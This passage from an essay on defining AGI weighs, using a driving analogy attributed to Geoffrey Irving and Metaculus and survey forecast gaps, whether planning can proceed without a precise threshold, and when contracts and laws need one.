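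The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving made a related argument in June 2026, when he compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. The region's exact boundary matters only near the end of the trip. For a driver leaving New York, about 2,900 miles away, the distance changes by less than 1% depending on whether the Bay Area begins at Vacaville or at Vallejo, some 25 miles further on. She can plan fuel and hotels without settling the question, but once she reaches Vacaville, she needs to know where the boundary is to say whether she has arrived.

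People can plan for AGI without settling its definition if the possible thresholds are close together compared with the time left before reaching them, and if nobody has to act at the exact moment one is crossed. A university deciding in 2013 whether to teach AI safety did not need to know which definition would prevail. A person choosing a career today doesn't need to know either, if all the plausible thresholds are more than a decade away or all of them are close.

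The forecasts suggest that the thresholds are often not close together. In October 2025 the median dates on Metaculus were two years away for weakly general AI and almost eight for general AI, so the gap between them was longer than the expected wait for the first. By the second half of 2026 the gap had narrowed to about three years, but the median date for weakly general AI was then only about a year away. In the 2024 survey, the gap between all tasks and all occupations is larger still, at 56 years, when the date for all tasks was only 18 years ahead. That gap is a different problem, because the two questions describe almost the same achievement. Respondents' forecasts vary with how the achievement is described, and a more precise definition would not necessarily change that.

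A loose definition also fails when something depends on whether AGI has arrived. Navlab's 98.2% was a good measure of progress for its engineers, but an official deciding whether passengers may sleep in the car has to know about the other 1.8%. A contract that changes when a company reaches AGI needs an exact threshold, and so does a law that requires a licence at that point. The announcements of September 2026 also needed one to give the public any information.

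Irving's comparison also depends on everyone driving to the same region. But skill and breadth can grow separately, as with the pocket calculator, which Musser calls superhuman but narrow. A company might be watching for AI that can do most paid work, and a researcher for AI that learns from as little experience as a child does. More data and computing could bring the first kind much closer and leave the second about as far away as before.
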